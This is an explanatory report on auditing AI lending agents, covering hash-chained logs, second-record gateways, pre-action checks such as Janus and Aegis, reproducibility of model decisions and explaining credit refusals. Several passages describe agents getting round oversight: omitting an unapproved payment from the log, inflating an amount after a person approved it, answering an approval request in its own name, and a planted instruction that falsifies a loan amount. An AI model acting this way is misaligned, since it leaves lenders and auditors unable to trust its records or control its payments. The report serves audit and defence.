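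Shaw tested how often this happens in one system, Oathpost, which decides whether each tool call may go ahead and saves the decision before it answers. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze or slowed the system and the services it depends on in 13 ways. No decision that reached a client was missing from the log. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before it was safely on disk, and crashed it again. The log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs, but every chain still passed verification. A lender can avoid this loss with the right setting, but an auditor who checks only the chain won't notice if the setting is wrong.

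The log also contained 287 decisions whose answers never arrived and 4,548 whose answers arrived too late to use, so an entry permitting a payment does not prove that the payment happened. Shaw ran all the tests on one laptop, with an honest operator and every tool call passing through the system, and did not test a power failure.

Software can also fail to write an entry, and checking the log alone can't reveal the omission. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two versions of the same month. In one, the agent made three payments, all with approval. In the other, it also made a fourth without approval and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any test that uses only the log must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Signing the log doesn't help, because the same software signs it in both cases.

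An auditor can disprove the claim "a person approves every loan above $25,000" by finding one such loan paid out with no approval, as long as the record of approvals is complete. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any exception. Zhao assumes that the independent record is accurate and illustrates the method with constructed records, so nobody yet knows how well it works in a real audit.

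Financial auditors have long compared records in both directions. To test whether the logged payments occurred, an auditor looks up each one on the lender's bank statement. To test whether the log is complete, the auditor starts from the bank statement and looks for each payment in the log. This second comparison would reveal an extra payment to the bakery that was missing from the log. Bank statements don't show actions that move no money, such as the agent reading another customer's tax return. To check for those, the lender needs another independent record, such as one kept by the system that stores the tax returns.

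When every available record is incomplete, an auditor may still be able to estimate how much is missing by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one log has 900 actions, another has 800, and 720 appear in both. The first log contains 90% of the actions in the second (720 out of 800). If it also contains 90% of all actions, the true total is 1,000. The two logs together contain 980 different actions, so about 20 are in neither.

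Theodoro tested a version of this method on recorded agent sessions while crashing the components that collected the logs. The method's 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and if those count as failures, the study no longer shows that the method met its target of 90%. The method also depended on a record of the final state of the systems the agent had changed. With only the two activity logs, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

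The estimate can also fail without warning, which is a more serious problem for an auditor. In a simulation where the activity logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the estimated range contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet was almost as narrow as before. Someone hiding payments would choose which ones to hide, so the method suits accidental losses better than fraud. A lender would do better to route every payment through one system that numbers them.

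### Who writes the log

Programmers call the software around the model the harness. It passes text to and from the model, carries out the model's tool calls and, in the bakery's run, writes the log. The harness can record things wrongly, and a hash chain will preserve those errors along with the rest of the log.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can verify even when the records in it are false. They added a hash chain to the harness of aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

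Harnesses also lose information when nobody tampers with the log. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls at once, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Across all the agents tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records had faults that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of them came from SWE-agent.

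Dai and colleagues also used language models to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Human reviewers checked a sample of the models' other verdicts, but none from this examination.

Careful reading is not enough to establish that a log is complete and unaltered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three language models and a group of people to spot the changes.

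| Reader | Altered records it flagged | Unaltered records it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The alterations were deliberately subtle, because an earlier test had rejected any that were easy to see. Still, an auditor who relied on the best of these readers would miss about half of the alterations.

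A second record works much better. Dai and colleagues placed a gateway between the harness and the model and logged everything that passed through it, as well as every program the agent started and every file it changed. The harness could not write to this second log or reach the model by another route. A simple program then compared the two records. Entries found only in the second log had been omitted from the harness's record, and entries found only in the harness's record had been invented or edited.

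On 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. It also flagged 15 records that no one had altered but from which SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. An earlier test on five record formats found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, until the researchers added exceptions after seeing those records.

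The invented lender could build the same arrangement with a gateway that every tool call must pass through. Only the gateway, not the agent, would hold the passwords for the credit bureau and the payment system, so a call that skipped the gateway would fail. If the harness's log then showed one payment to the bakery and the gateway's log showed two, the auditor would know to investigate the discrepancy. A different team should run the gateway, because otherwise one administrator could alter both logs. If the lender rents its language model, the provider's stored copies of the model calls can serve as a third record. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own log exactly.

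The experiment covered five coding agents on fourteen short tasks, so the detection rates may not carry over to lending. An attacker who knows the rules can also look for gaps. When a language model with the rules generated false entries, the comparison caught all the newly written text but missed all 35 entries that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line change to the program stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

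Two matching records can also both be wrong. If the document agent misread the bakery's revenue, both logs will contain the same wrong figure, and an auditor can find the mistake only by checking the bank statements.

### Checking and recording before the agent acts

Even a log that is complete and unaltered may not contain what the auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* divides auditability into five dimensions, and a system can fail on any one of them while meeting the others.

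| Dimension | What the auditor has to establish for the bakery's loan |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did, including the amount and the account it paid |
| Lifecycle coverage | What happened around the payment, such as the blocked first attempt and the approval |
| Policy checkability | Whether the log has the fields needed to decide if the agent kept to the $25,000 rule |
| Responsibility attribution | Which people, agents and systems led to the payment |
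| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have changed the record unnoticed |

*Auditable Agents* rates evidence integrity from 0 (no protection) through 1 (append-only) and 2 (hash-chained) to 3 (signed). The false records in *Hearsay* would have reached level 2, because the scale measures protection against later changes, not whether the entries were true.

*Auditable Agents* reports 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, from a scan of six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent. Almost two thirds of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The paper argues that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not examine any logs, and findings from research projects may not apply to software inside banks.

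The paper also tests whether checking and recording each tool call before it runs would slow an agent down. Software called Aegis intercepted 1,000 calls in a row, compared each with a set of rules and wrote a signed, hash-chained record. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, an application with a dozen queries would take about a tenth of a second longer. False alarms would be a bigger problem for the invented lender, because Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, a rate that would produce about 290 false alarms a day.

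Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set. The research group behind *Auditable Agents* built both the scanner and Aegis, and has not yet fully audited a working system.

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that saves the proposed action, the decision on it and any human answer in a signed hash chain before the action can take effect. If the system crashes between these two steps, the log may show a payment that never went out, but no payment should go out without a record.

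To test this, Arslan killed the coordinating program 225 times, covering every step of a set of scenarios, and each time the resumed run ended as an uninterrupted one would have. In a separate 72-hour test, the program that writes the log survived 81,033 crashes with no damage to the chain. The only loss was one of 40 confirmed entries, which disappeared in a drill when a backup copy took over from a failed main copy. The remaining log still passed verification, as in Shaw's experiment.

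An auditor can check a Janus log offline using only the log and a public key. On a laptop, the check took 254.5 seconds for 100 million events, or about three and a half years of entries at the fictional lender. Another program recomputes each decision from the facts recorded with it, without running the language model again.

Arslan then tried Janus on consumer loans with a limit of €5,000. A language model read 50 invented applications and recommended whether to approve each one. One agent worked under Janus, where a separate program checked the amount. The other agent ran without Janus, received the same model outputs, and paid whenever the model recommended approval.

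When the model's instructions mentioned the limit, the model rejected every application above it, and neither agent overpaid. Arslan then deleted the sentence that gave the limit. That sentence had also told the model that amounts were in cents, so the model began rejecting ordinary loans. Once the instructions gave the unit again, the model approved six loans over the limit, including €15,000 for solar panels. The plain agent paid all six, while Janus paid none of them.

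The result is weak evidence that Janus prevents bad loans, because a three-line check of the amount would also have stopped the plain agent, as Arslan acknowledges. Janus adds a signed record of why it refused each loan. The trial used one model and 50 applications that Arslan wrote. It also relied on the agent's software to obey refusals, and software that ignored one could still have paid out the loan.

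Janus checks the amount that the model reports, which may differ from the amount the customer requested. In one application, a planted instruction made the model record a request for €40,000 as €4,000, so the log contained a false amount even though it was complete and unaltered. The model then rejected the loan for another reason. When Arslan replaced the model's recommendation with automatic approval, Janus paid the €4,000, along with several other loans whose amounts the model had understated.

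While designing the trial, Arslan also found that Janus could apply a person's approval to the wrong proposal. The agent asked for approval of an amount of 100, raised it to 1,000,000 while waiting, and then used the approval for the larger amount. Janus had tied the approval to the agent's attempt at the step, not to the amount. The log passed its audit because each decision was consistent with the facts recorded beside it, and the audit never compared the amount the person saw with the amount the agent used.

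Arslan changed Janus so that it locks the proposal when it goes to a person, then found and closed five ways around the lock. A later outside review found that an agent could answer, in its own name, a request meant for a person, and again the audit did not flag this. An auditor of the bakery's loan should therefore check that the terms in the approval match those in the payment, and that the name on the approval belongs to a loan officer.

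## Why a logged decision may not be reproducible

The auditor may want to rerun the decision on the bakery's loan, for example to find out whether the agent would have offered the loan if it had known that the true monthly revenue was $15,700, not $31,400. Fourteen months later, that may be impossible even if the log is complete and unaltered. The company that hosts the language model may have retired it, and even the same model can answer the same request differently. The credit bureau will return new data, which include the $48,000 loan. The lender may also have rearranged its agents, for instance by adding one that checks for fraud.

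A rerun can match the original to different degrees. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, separates three.

| What repeats | In a rerun of the bakery's application |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The agent again offers $48,000 over five years |
| Process | It also looks up the same information, gets the same figures and applies the same rules |
| Exact trace | Every piece of text the model writes is also the same, word for word |

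The lender also needs to compare reruns with the original decision, not just with each other. If it runs the bakery's application ten times today and gets ten refusals, today's system is consistent but has not reproduced the original approval.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, a seed (a number that fixes the random choices) is meant to make the picks repeatable.

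Neither setting guarantees the same text, because the probabilities can shift slightly. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change how the computer does the calculation. The reply about the bakery may therefore depend on who else was using the server at the time. Reusing stored calculations from earlier requests can have a similar effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

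*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these shifts were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A rerun is therefore likely to reproduce a clear approval but may change the decision on a borderline application.

Model providers promise only limited reproducibility. In *Advanced usage*, OpenAI offers "(mostly) deterministic outputs" to customers who set a seed. Microsoft warns that replies can vary even when the seed and system fingerprint are the same. OpenAI describes the fingerprint as a code that identifies the combination of model weights (the numbers that make up the model), infrastructure and settings behind a reply. A lender that logs the fingerprint can see that this combination has changed, but can't restore the old one.

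### The verifiability gap

Han calls the shortfall between the evidence an auditor needs and the evidence a firm can provide the verifiability gap. In slightly simplified notation,

G = max(0, ρ(A) − V)

where A is the authority the agent used, ρ(A) is the amount of verification that this authority requires, and V is the amount that the firm's records make possible. The gap can't fall below zero, so a firm with more evidence than it needs simply has no gap.

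The gap is specific to one decision and one audit, because it depends on who is checking, which standard they apply and how much time has passed. A lender can close it by keeping more evidence or by giving the agent less authority, since an agent that summarises the bakery's accounts needs less verification than one that pays out $48,000.

Nobody has yet measured the gap for a real decision. Han gives a test in bits, which requires the stored record to hold at least as much information as remains unknown about the process once the outcome is known. But Han notes that a firm could pass this test by storing irrelevant data. V has two parts, explainability and reproducibility, and Han's four studies measure only reproducibility.

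### Han's four studies

The first study used 32 invented cases, eight each on credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio rebalancing. Han ran each case three times on each of four Claude Opus releases that came out over 185 days. The second release matched the first on the most common answer in every case. Agreement then fell to 29 of the 32 cases (0.906). Every changed answer was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". Different cases changed in the third and fourth releases, so a firm that knew the overall agreement rate still couldn't tell which past decisions to check.

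Han also tested how much the settings matter, running llama3.2:3b, a small three-billion-parameter model, on a local computer. At temperature zero, all five runs of each case gave the same answer, whether one agent or ten handled it. Without a fixed temperature or seed, an average of 83% of runs gave a case's most common answer with one agent, and 74% with ten.

The hosted models were nearly as consistent as the local one at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, run at temperature zero on a fixed, dated release, departed from its usual answer once in 320 runs. Claude Opus 5, which does not accept a temperature setting, did so once in 960 runs. In that run it cited a single delinquency and referred a credit application that it otherwise approved. One deviation per model is too few to estimate a rate, and Han presents both as counterexamples to the idea that a hosted model always gives the same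 answer.

The second study changed only how the agents were arranged. The first few read the case, later ones read only their reports, and the last one decided. At temperature zero, a single agent and a chain of ten each made the same decisions every time they were run, but the two setups agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A lender that splits one agent's job among ten may therefore change whom it lends to, even if its lending policy stays the same.

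Han then varied the number of agents from one to fifty without fixing the temperature. No case produced exactly the same trace in all five runs. The numbers and recommended actions matched across runs at every stage in 8 of the 32 cases with one agent and in none with five or more. Part of that drop occurs because a longer chain has more stages that can differ.

Agreement on the outcome fell from 91% with one agent to 75% with five, then rose to 88% with forty. The longer chain had begun to treat different cases alike, so the rise was not necessarily an improvement. With forty agents, it escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including some that shorter chains had cleared.

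The third study used a simple statistical model instead of a language model. Han fitted a logistic regression on five variables to 5,808 records from FICO's public data on home equity credit lines. A refreshed version used the same code and thresholds with 7,745 records. Both versions scored 1,937 other applications. Scores below 0.45 meant approval, scores from 0.45 up to 0.55 meant referral to a person, and higher scores meant denial.

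The two versions were almost equally accurate by a standard measure (0.7901 and 0.7899, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but they gave different decisions for 23 applicants. One of them, case 2270, scored 0.5580 under the old version and 0.5488 under the new one, and that drop of 0.0092 changed a denial to a referral. An auditor with only the new model could not reproduce the denial, however many times they ran it. All 23 applicants had scored within 0.0161 of a threshold under the old version. Switching versions also changed at least 14 decisions under every other pair of thresholds that Han tried.

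At the same rate, a refresh would change about 24 of the invented lender's 2,000 daily decisions. This problem is easy to solve by keeping the old model, and a lender has no good excuse not to, since the model consists of only sixteen numbers (five weights, a constant, and an average and a spread for each variable). Once Han restored it, it returned 0.5580 every time.

The fourth study repeated the agent experiment on 32 of these real applications, none of which were among the 23. The old scoring model had denied 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10. The table shows the results for llama3.2:3b.

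| Agents | Temperature | Runs that gave the most common answer | Most common answers for the 32 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero | 100% | Approve 32 |
| 1 | Not set | 86% | Approve 32 |
| 2 | Not set | 66% | Refer 22, deny 7, approve 3 |
| 10 | Not set | 62% | Deny 19, refer 13 |
| 30 | Not set | 76% | Deny 26, refer 6 |
| 50 | Not set | 74% | Deny 30, refer 2 |

The single agent at temperature zero also reproduced its exact trace for every application, so it would score perfectly on any test of reproducibility. But it approved every applicant, including the 12 the scoring model had denied. A firm that measures consistency should also check that its agent distinguishes between cases.

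Han argues that long chains of agents converge on a default answer. The table supports this only in part, because the single agent already had a default, and adding a second agent made the answers more varied. The models were also far weaker than those a bank would probably use. Claude Sonnet 5, which Han tested on the invented cases, started with much more varied answers but still lost 68% of that variety in the longest chain.

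### Other measurements in financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift*, IBM researchers Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models 16 times on each of three tasks and compared the exact text of the replies. The tasks were answering questions about company filings, writing database queries and summarising information for clients. At temperature zero, two models with seven and eight billion parameters gave identical text every time. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did so for queries and summaries but was only 75% consistent on the questions about filings. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, was 12.5% consistent on each task.

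The evidence is thin for Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusion that firms should use the small models for regulated work. They tested only one model of the largest size, so they can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models. Their measure also counts a changed word as a failure even if the answer means the same. The large hosted models that Han tested almost never varied in their decisions, and the results for Han's small model show the danger of choosing a model because it is consistent.

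Agents that choose their own tool calls vary more. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 synthetic cases, half of them compliance alerts and half data errors.

| Share of runs that matched the most common… | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95% | 94% |
| Order of tools | 69% | 67% |
| Order of tools, with inputs and results | 52% | 45% |

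In all three runs of one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem. But in the first run it worded one search differently and found no history, while in the other two it found a record of 50 earlier cases. Some differences matter less, such as a reworded reason for escalating.

Han's hosted models were over 99% consistent in their decisions, more than Khatchadourian's agents were. Part of the difference is probably that Han gave the models the whole case at once, whereas Khatchadourian's agents had to decide what to look up.

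An agent can reach the same decision through different tool calls, and the difference can matter. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 earlier runs. On data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but it used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. Given a negative trade price, it chose to quarantine the record every time but only once called the tool that alerts a person.

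Average scores can hide changes in individual decisions between runs. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, ran three commercial models three times each, and their scores on questions and reasoning had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. A bank that tracks only the average would see a stable system even if a customer's application changed from approval to denial.

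### What a firm would have to keep

Han recommends that firms keep an "executable evidence bundle", meaning everything needed to run the decision again. For the invented lender, it would contain the items below.

| Item | Who holds it | What a hosted provider may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, tool calls and their results | Lender | Nothing |
| Prompts, code, arrangement of agents and the messages between them | Lender | Nothing |
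| Scoring model, lending policy and thresholds | Lender | Nothing |
| Temperature, seed and other settings | Lender | The option to use them again |
| Written reasoning | Provider | The full text |
| Language model's weights | Provider | The weights |
| Serving software and hardware | Provider | Everything except, at most, a fingerprint |

Anthropic's documentation gives examples of the lower half of the table. *Model deprecations* states that the version of Anthropic's interface released on 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting for every model. The company's *Release notes* say that, for Claude Haiku 5.5, the interface leaves out the text of the model's reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary.

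The lender also has to record what its software actually did. In the older experiments, Khatchadourian found logs that listed a temperature of zero for Claude models, although the requests had never included that setting. The software also filled in a default decision when it couldn't find one in a reply, and the log didn't mark these defaults. Either error would mislead an auditor who tried to rerun the case.

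### Four options for a lender

A lender that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the weights and software indefinitely. This is the only option that allows a true rerun years later. The lender may have to accept a less capable model, and its results can still depend on which requests are processed in the same batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the usual fix, software whose results don't depend on the batch, slows every request, including those nobody will need to repeat. A lender could limit the slowdown by using the slower mode only for large loans.

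Pinning a hosted model, which means always requesting the same dated release, is easier but works only until the provider retires that release. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and a lender can use that time to rerun any decisions already in dispute. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in the model's name and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. If the invented lender had approved the bakery's loan on the day Sonnet 4.5 came out, the model would have been retired at about the time the payments stopped, with almost four years of the loan left. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again, but has given no date.

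The lender can also reduce the agent's authority. Suppose the language model only collects the bakery's figures, and the scoring model and a written policy decide whether it gets a loan and on what terms. The lender can preserve both, so it can rerun the decision even though it can't rerun the language model. An auditor can enter the correct revenue of $15,700 into the old scoring model and see whether the bakery would have qualified.

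Finally, the lender can accept a record that an auditor can check but not rerun. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that replays a run without calling the model. When the agent's code repeats a request, the software uses the request's fingerprint to find and return the recorded reply. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), such a replay needs the same code and settings, a record of every model reply, tool result and other outside input, and software that otherwise behaves predictably.

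A replay of the bakery's run would confirm that the lender's software handled the model's replies correctly, for example by blocking the payment until the officer approved it. It can't show what the model would have done with a revenue of $15,700, because no reply to that question exists. Asking a newer model doesn't help much either. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, calls this "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

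For most lenders, combining the last two options is probably best. In the bakery's case, an auditor can find the wrong revenue figure without an exact rerun by comparing the log with the bank statements. A rerun would be more useful for finding out how often the old model made that kind of mistake, which the lender can do while the model is still available.

### Were human decisions ever reproducible?

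A lender could fairly object that nobody could rerun a loan officer either. Han acknowledges that lenders used to justify a refusal by pointing to a human underwriter or by rerunning a fixed model. If an officer's file, the policy and the reasons written at the time were enough to defend a decision, it's hard to see why defending an agent's decision should require reproducing its trace word for word.

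The argument that human loan officers' decisions can't be rerun either is much weaker for a lender that replaces a fixed scoring model with an agent, because that lender could rerun its decisions before and now can't. An officer can also answer questions later, such as whether she noticed that some of a bakery's income came from its own accounts. She may not remember well, but nobody can question a retired model.

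A provider's update can also affect every lender that rents the model. Han calculates from public filings in six large US states that two systems lenders already share, owned by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, evaluated between 78% and 90% of automated mortgage decisions each year from 2019 to 2023. The filings don't show whether lenders can rerun old decisions on those systems, and Han did not find that an update had made past decisions unverifiable at several lenders at once.

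A lender could test whether people are more consistent than agents by giving its officers the same files twice, some months apart. Neither Han nor Khatchadourian did this, so there is no human figure to compare with the 94–95% agreement of Khatchadourian's agents.

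## Explaining a credit or fraud score

The scoring model that the invented lender's agent calls is easier to explain than the agent, because it takes a fixed list of inputs and returns one number. The agent is built on a language model, and the explanations it writes of its own choices raise separate problems.

Suppose the bakery's file had included several late payments. The lender converts the model's estimated chance of default into a score, with higher scores meaning lower risk, and requires at least 600. The bakery scores 570, so the agent refuses the $48,000 loan. No loan officer sees the file, because the lender's $25,000 rule covers only loans that the agent would pay out.

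In the FSB draft's terms, a global explanation gives the main drivers of the score across all borrowers, and a local explanation gives the drivers for one borrower. Existing debt might matter most across the lender's 2,000 daily applications, while late payments matter most for the bakery. If the lender relied on the global explanation and told the bakery that debt was the problem, it would be giving the wrong reason.

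Some models are readable by design. A person can follow a decision tree from one yes-or-no question to the next. A generalised additive model calculates points for each input separately and adds them up. Other models combine hundreds of trees or thousands of parameters, so nobody can trace a score by reading them. For these, firms use methods that probe the finished model from outside. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, describes three: SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. It cites a British survey in which financial firms most often used SHAP and simple rankings of inputs by importance.

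### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP is a feature-attribution method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's own values and all the others have reference values, such as those of a typical applicant. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when input i switches from the reference value to the applicant's. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

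With two inputs there are only two orderings, so the bakery's case needs four (invented) scores.

| Cash flow | Payment record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 620 |
| The bakery's | Typical | 640 |
| Typical | The bakery's | 560 |
| The bakery's | The bakery's | 570 |

If cash flow switches first, it adds 20 points (620 to 640), and the late payments then take away 70 (640 to 570). If the late payments switch first, they take away 60 (620 to 560), and cash flow then adds 10 (560 to 570). Averaging the two orderings gives +15 for cash flow and −65 for late payments. These shares sum to −50, the whole difference between 620 and 570.

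The orderings give different results because good cash flow raises the score less for an applicant who pays late. If the two effects added up, the bakery would score 580 (620 + 20 − 60). Its actual score is 10 points lower, and neither input alone accounts for the difference. The Shapley rule assigns half of it to each input, which is reasonable but only a convention.

The number of scores doubles with each extra input, so 20 inputs need more than a million. SHAP software therefore estimates the shares or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) instead sorts a credit model's inputs into six blocks, which takes 64 scores per comparison and gives exact shares. It also compares the applicant with several real applicants who passed and averages the results:

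Cⱼ(x) = Σ ωᵣ φⱼ(x, r)

Here x is the refused applicant, r is one of the reference applicants, φⱼ(x, r) is the share of block j in that comparison, and the weights ωᵣ add up to one.

Even when the calculation is exact, someone must decide which applicants belong in the comparison, as the paper acknowledges. That choice can reverse an explanation. Suppose the lender compares the bakery with applicants whose cash flow is excellent instead of typical. The first score in the table becomes 660 and the third becomes 580, while the other two stay the same. Late payments now contribute −75 and cash flow −15, so cash flow counts as a weakness instead of a strength, even though the model and the bakery haven't changed.

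Blocks also don't show which factor within them lowered the score. For example, if the block for revolving credit (cards and credit lines) accounts for most of a shortfall, the lender still doesn't know whether the cause was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, scores each one, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Because the alterations are random, a second run can give different coefficients. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compared LIME with SHAP on synthetic data and found SHAP more stable.

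### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest input change that would have reversed the decision. In the table, a typical payment record would have raised the bakery's score to 640, so the lender could write "we would have approved this loan if you had made your payments on time". Typical cash flow would have lowered the score to 560, so the lender could not truthfully write the same about cash flow.

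Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that such sentences may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations. Customers can understand them without a chart or any knowledge of the model. But a decision can usually be explained by several different changes. The bakery might also have passed with two late payments instead of five, or with a smaller loan. Which change is smallest depends on how the lender weighs a missed payment against a thousand dollars of debt, and the owner may be unable to make it. She can't undo a late payment and can only wait until it no longer counts.

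The advice can also be absurd. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) trained a decision tree on credit data with 700 good and 300 bad cases, then picked the refused applicant closest to approval. The model would have accepted that applicant if they had asked to borrow 38 more. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight (0.0614) for the same person.

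Both explanations described the model accurately and revealed a defect in it, since asking for more money shouldn't by itself make an applicant safer. A lender that screened out strange counterfactuals before sending its letters would prevent some confusion among customers, but it would also lose a useful warning about the model. Those cases should go to the people who test the model.

A counterfactual describes a past decision and doesn't guarantee the outcome of the next one. If refreshing the model turns a denial into a referral, as in Han's credit experiment, the new model's explanation doesn't account for the original denial. A lender therefore has to generate the reasons for a decision using the model that made it, and the safest time to do so is the same day.

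### From attribution to the refusal letter

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused borrowers a right to reasons, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must provide them. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official comments, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. If it refuses credit, the lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It may not say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or a qualifying score, so "You scored 570 and we require 600" is not enough.

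The rule covers business loans too. Firms with revenue of $1 million or less in the previous financial year get nearly the same treatment as consumers, although the lender may tell them of the refusal orally. The bakery is well under that limit, since even the inflated figure of $31,400 a month comes to about $377,000 a year. The lender must tell a larger firm of the refusal within a reasonable time, but has to give written reasons only if the firm asks for them in writing within 60 days.

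To write the letter, the lender computes each input's share of the shortfall and sets aside the inputs that helped the applicant, such as the bakery's cash flow. It ranks the rest by size and translates each into words, so that −65 for the payment record becomes "late payments on existing debts". According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one, even if its connection with creditworthiness looks obscure. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without stating whether the residence was too short.

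Under the comments, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum, or with the average among all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The two comparisons can produce different letters, as these invented points show.

| Factor | The bakery's points | Average just above the minimum | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
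|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading history | 60 | 100 | 40 | 105 | 45 |
| Payment record | 90 | 120 | 30 | 150 | 60 |
| Existing debt | 80 | 90 | 10 | 120 | 40 |

The bakery's main problem is its short trading history when it is compared with applicants who barely passed, but late payments when it is compared with all applicants. A letter based on either comparison would follow an accepted method. With only three factors, both letters would list all of them in some order, but if the model had fifty inputs, the letters could have few reasons in common.

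An agent makes the letter harder to write because the score may not be the reason for the refusal. If the bakery passes the scoring stage and the lender then refuses it on a judgement about its record, the comments require reasons from that second stage. If the score is borderline and judgement decides the application, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender whose agent weighs the score against other documents therefore can't base the letter on SHAP alone. It also needs to know what the agent relied on, which SHAP can't show because it explains only the score.

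The CFPB withdrew two circulars that lawyers often cite on AI and credit refusals on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The first, from 2022, covered complex algorithms. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), told lenders not to rely on the reasons in the CFPB's sample checklist if those weren't specific and accurate for the applicant.

The circulars interpreted a duty that Regulation B itself imposes, so the duty survives their withdrawal. The regulation makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 did not change this. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists changes on disparate impact (policies that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group), discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The Federal Reserve's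 *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended on that date, still has its section on notifications.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

European law focuses on how personal data are used. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the EU Court of Justice. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet Austria must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how.

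The Court added that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It said it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which comes close to recommending counterfactuals. A list of Shapley shares might not be enough without explaining how they relate to the outcome.

A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret can't simply refuse to give one. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. In a passage quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the judgment also requires the explanation to be concise and easily accessible.

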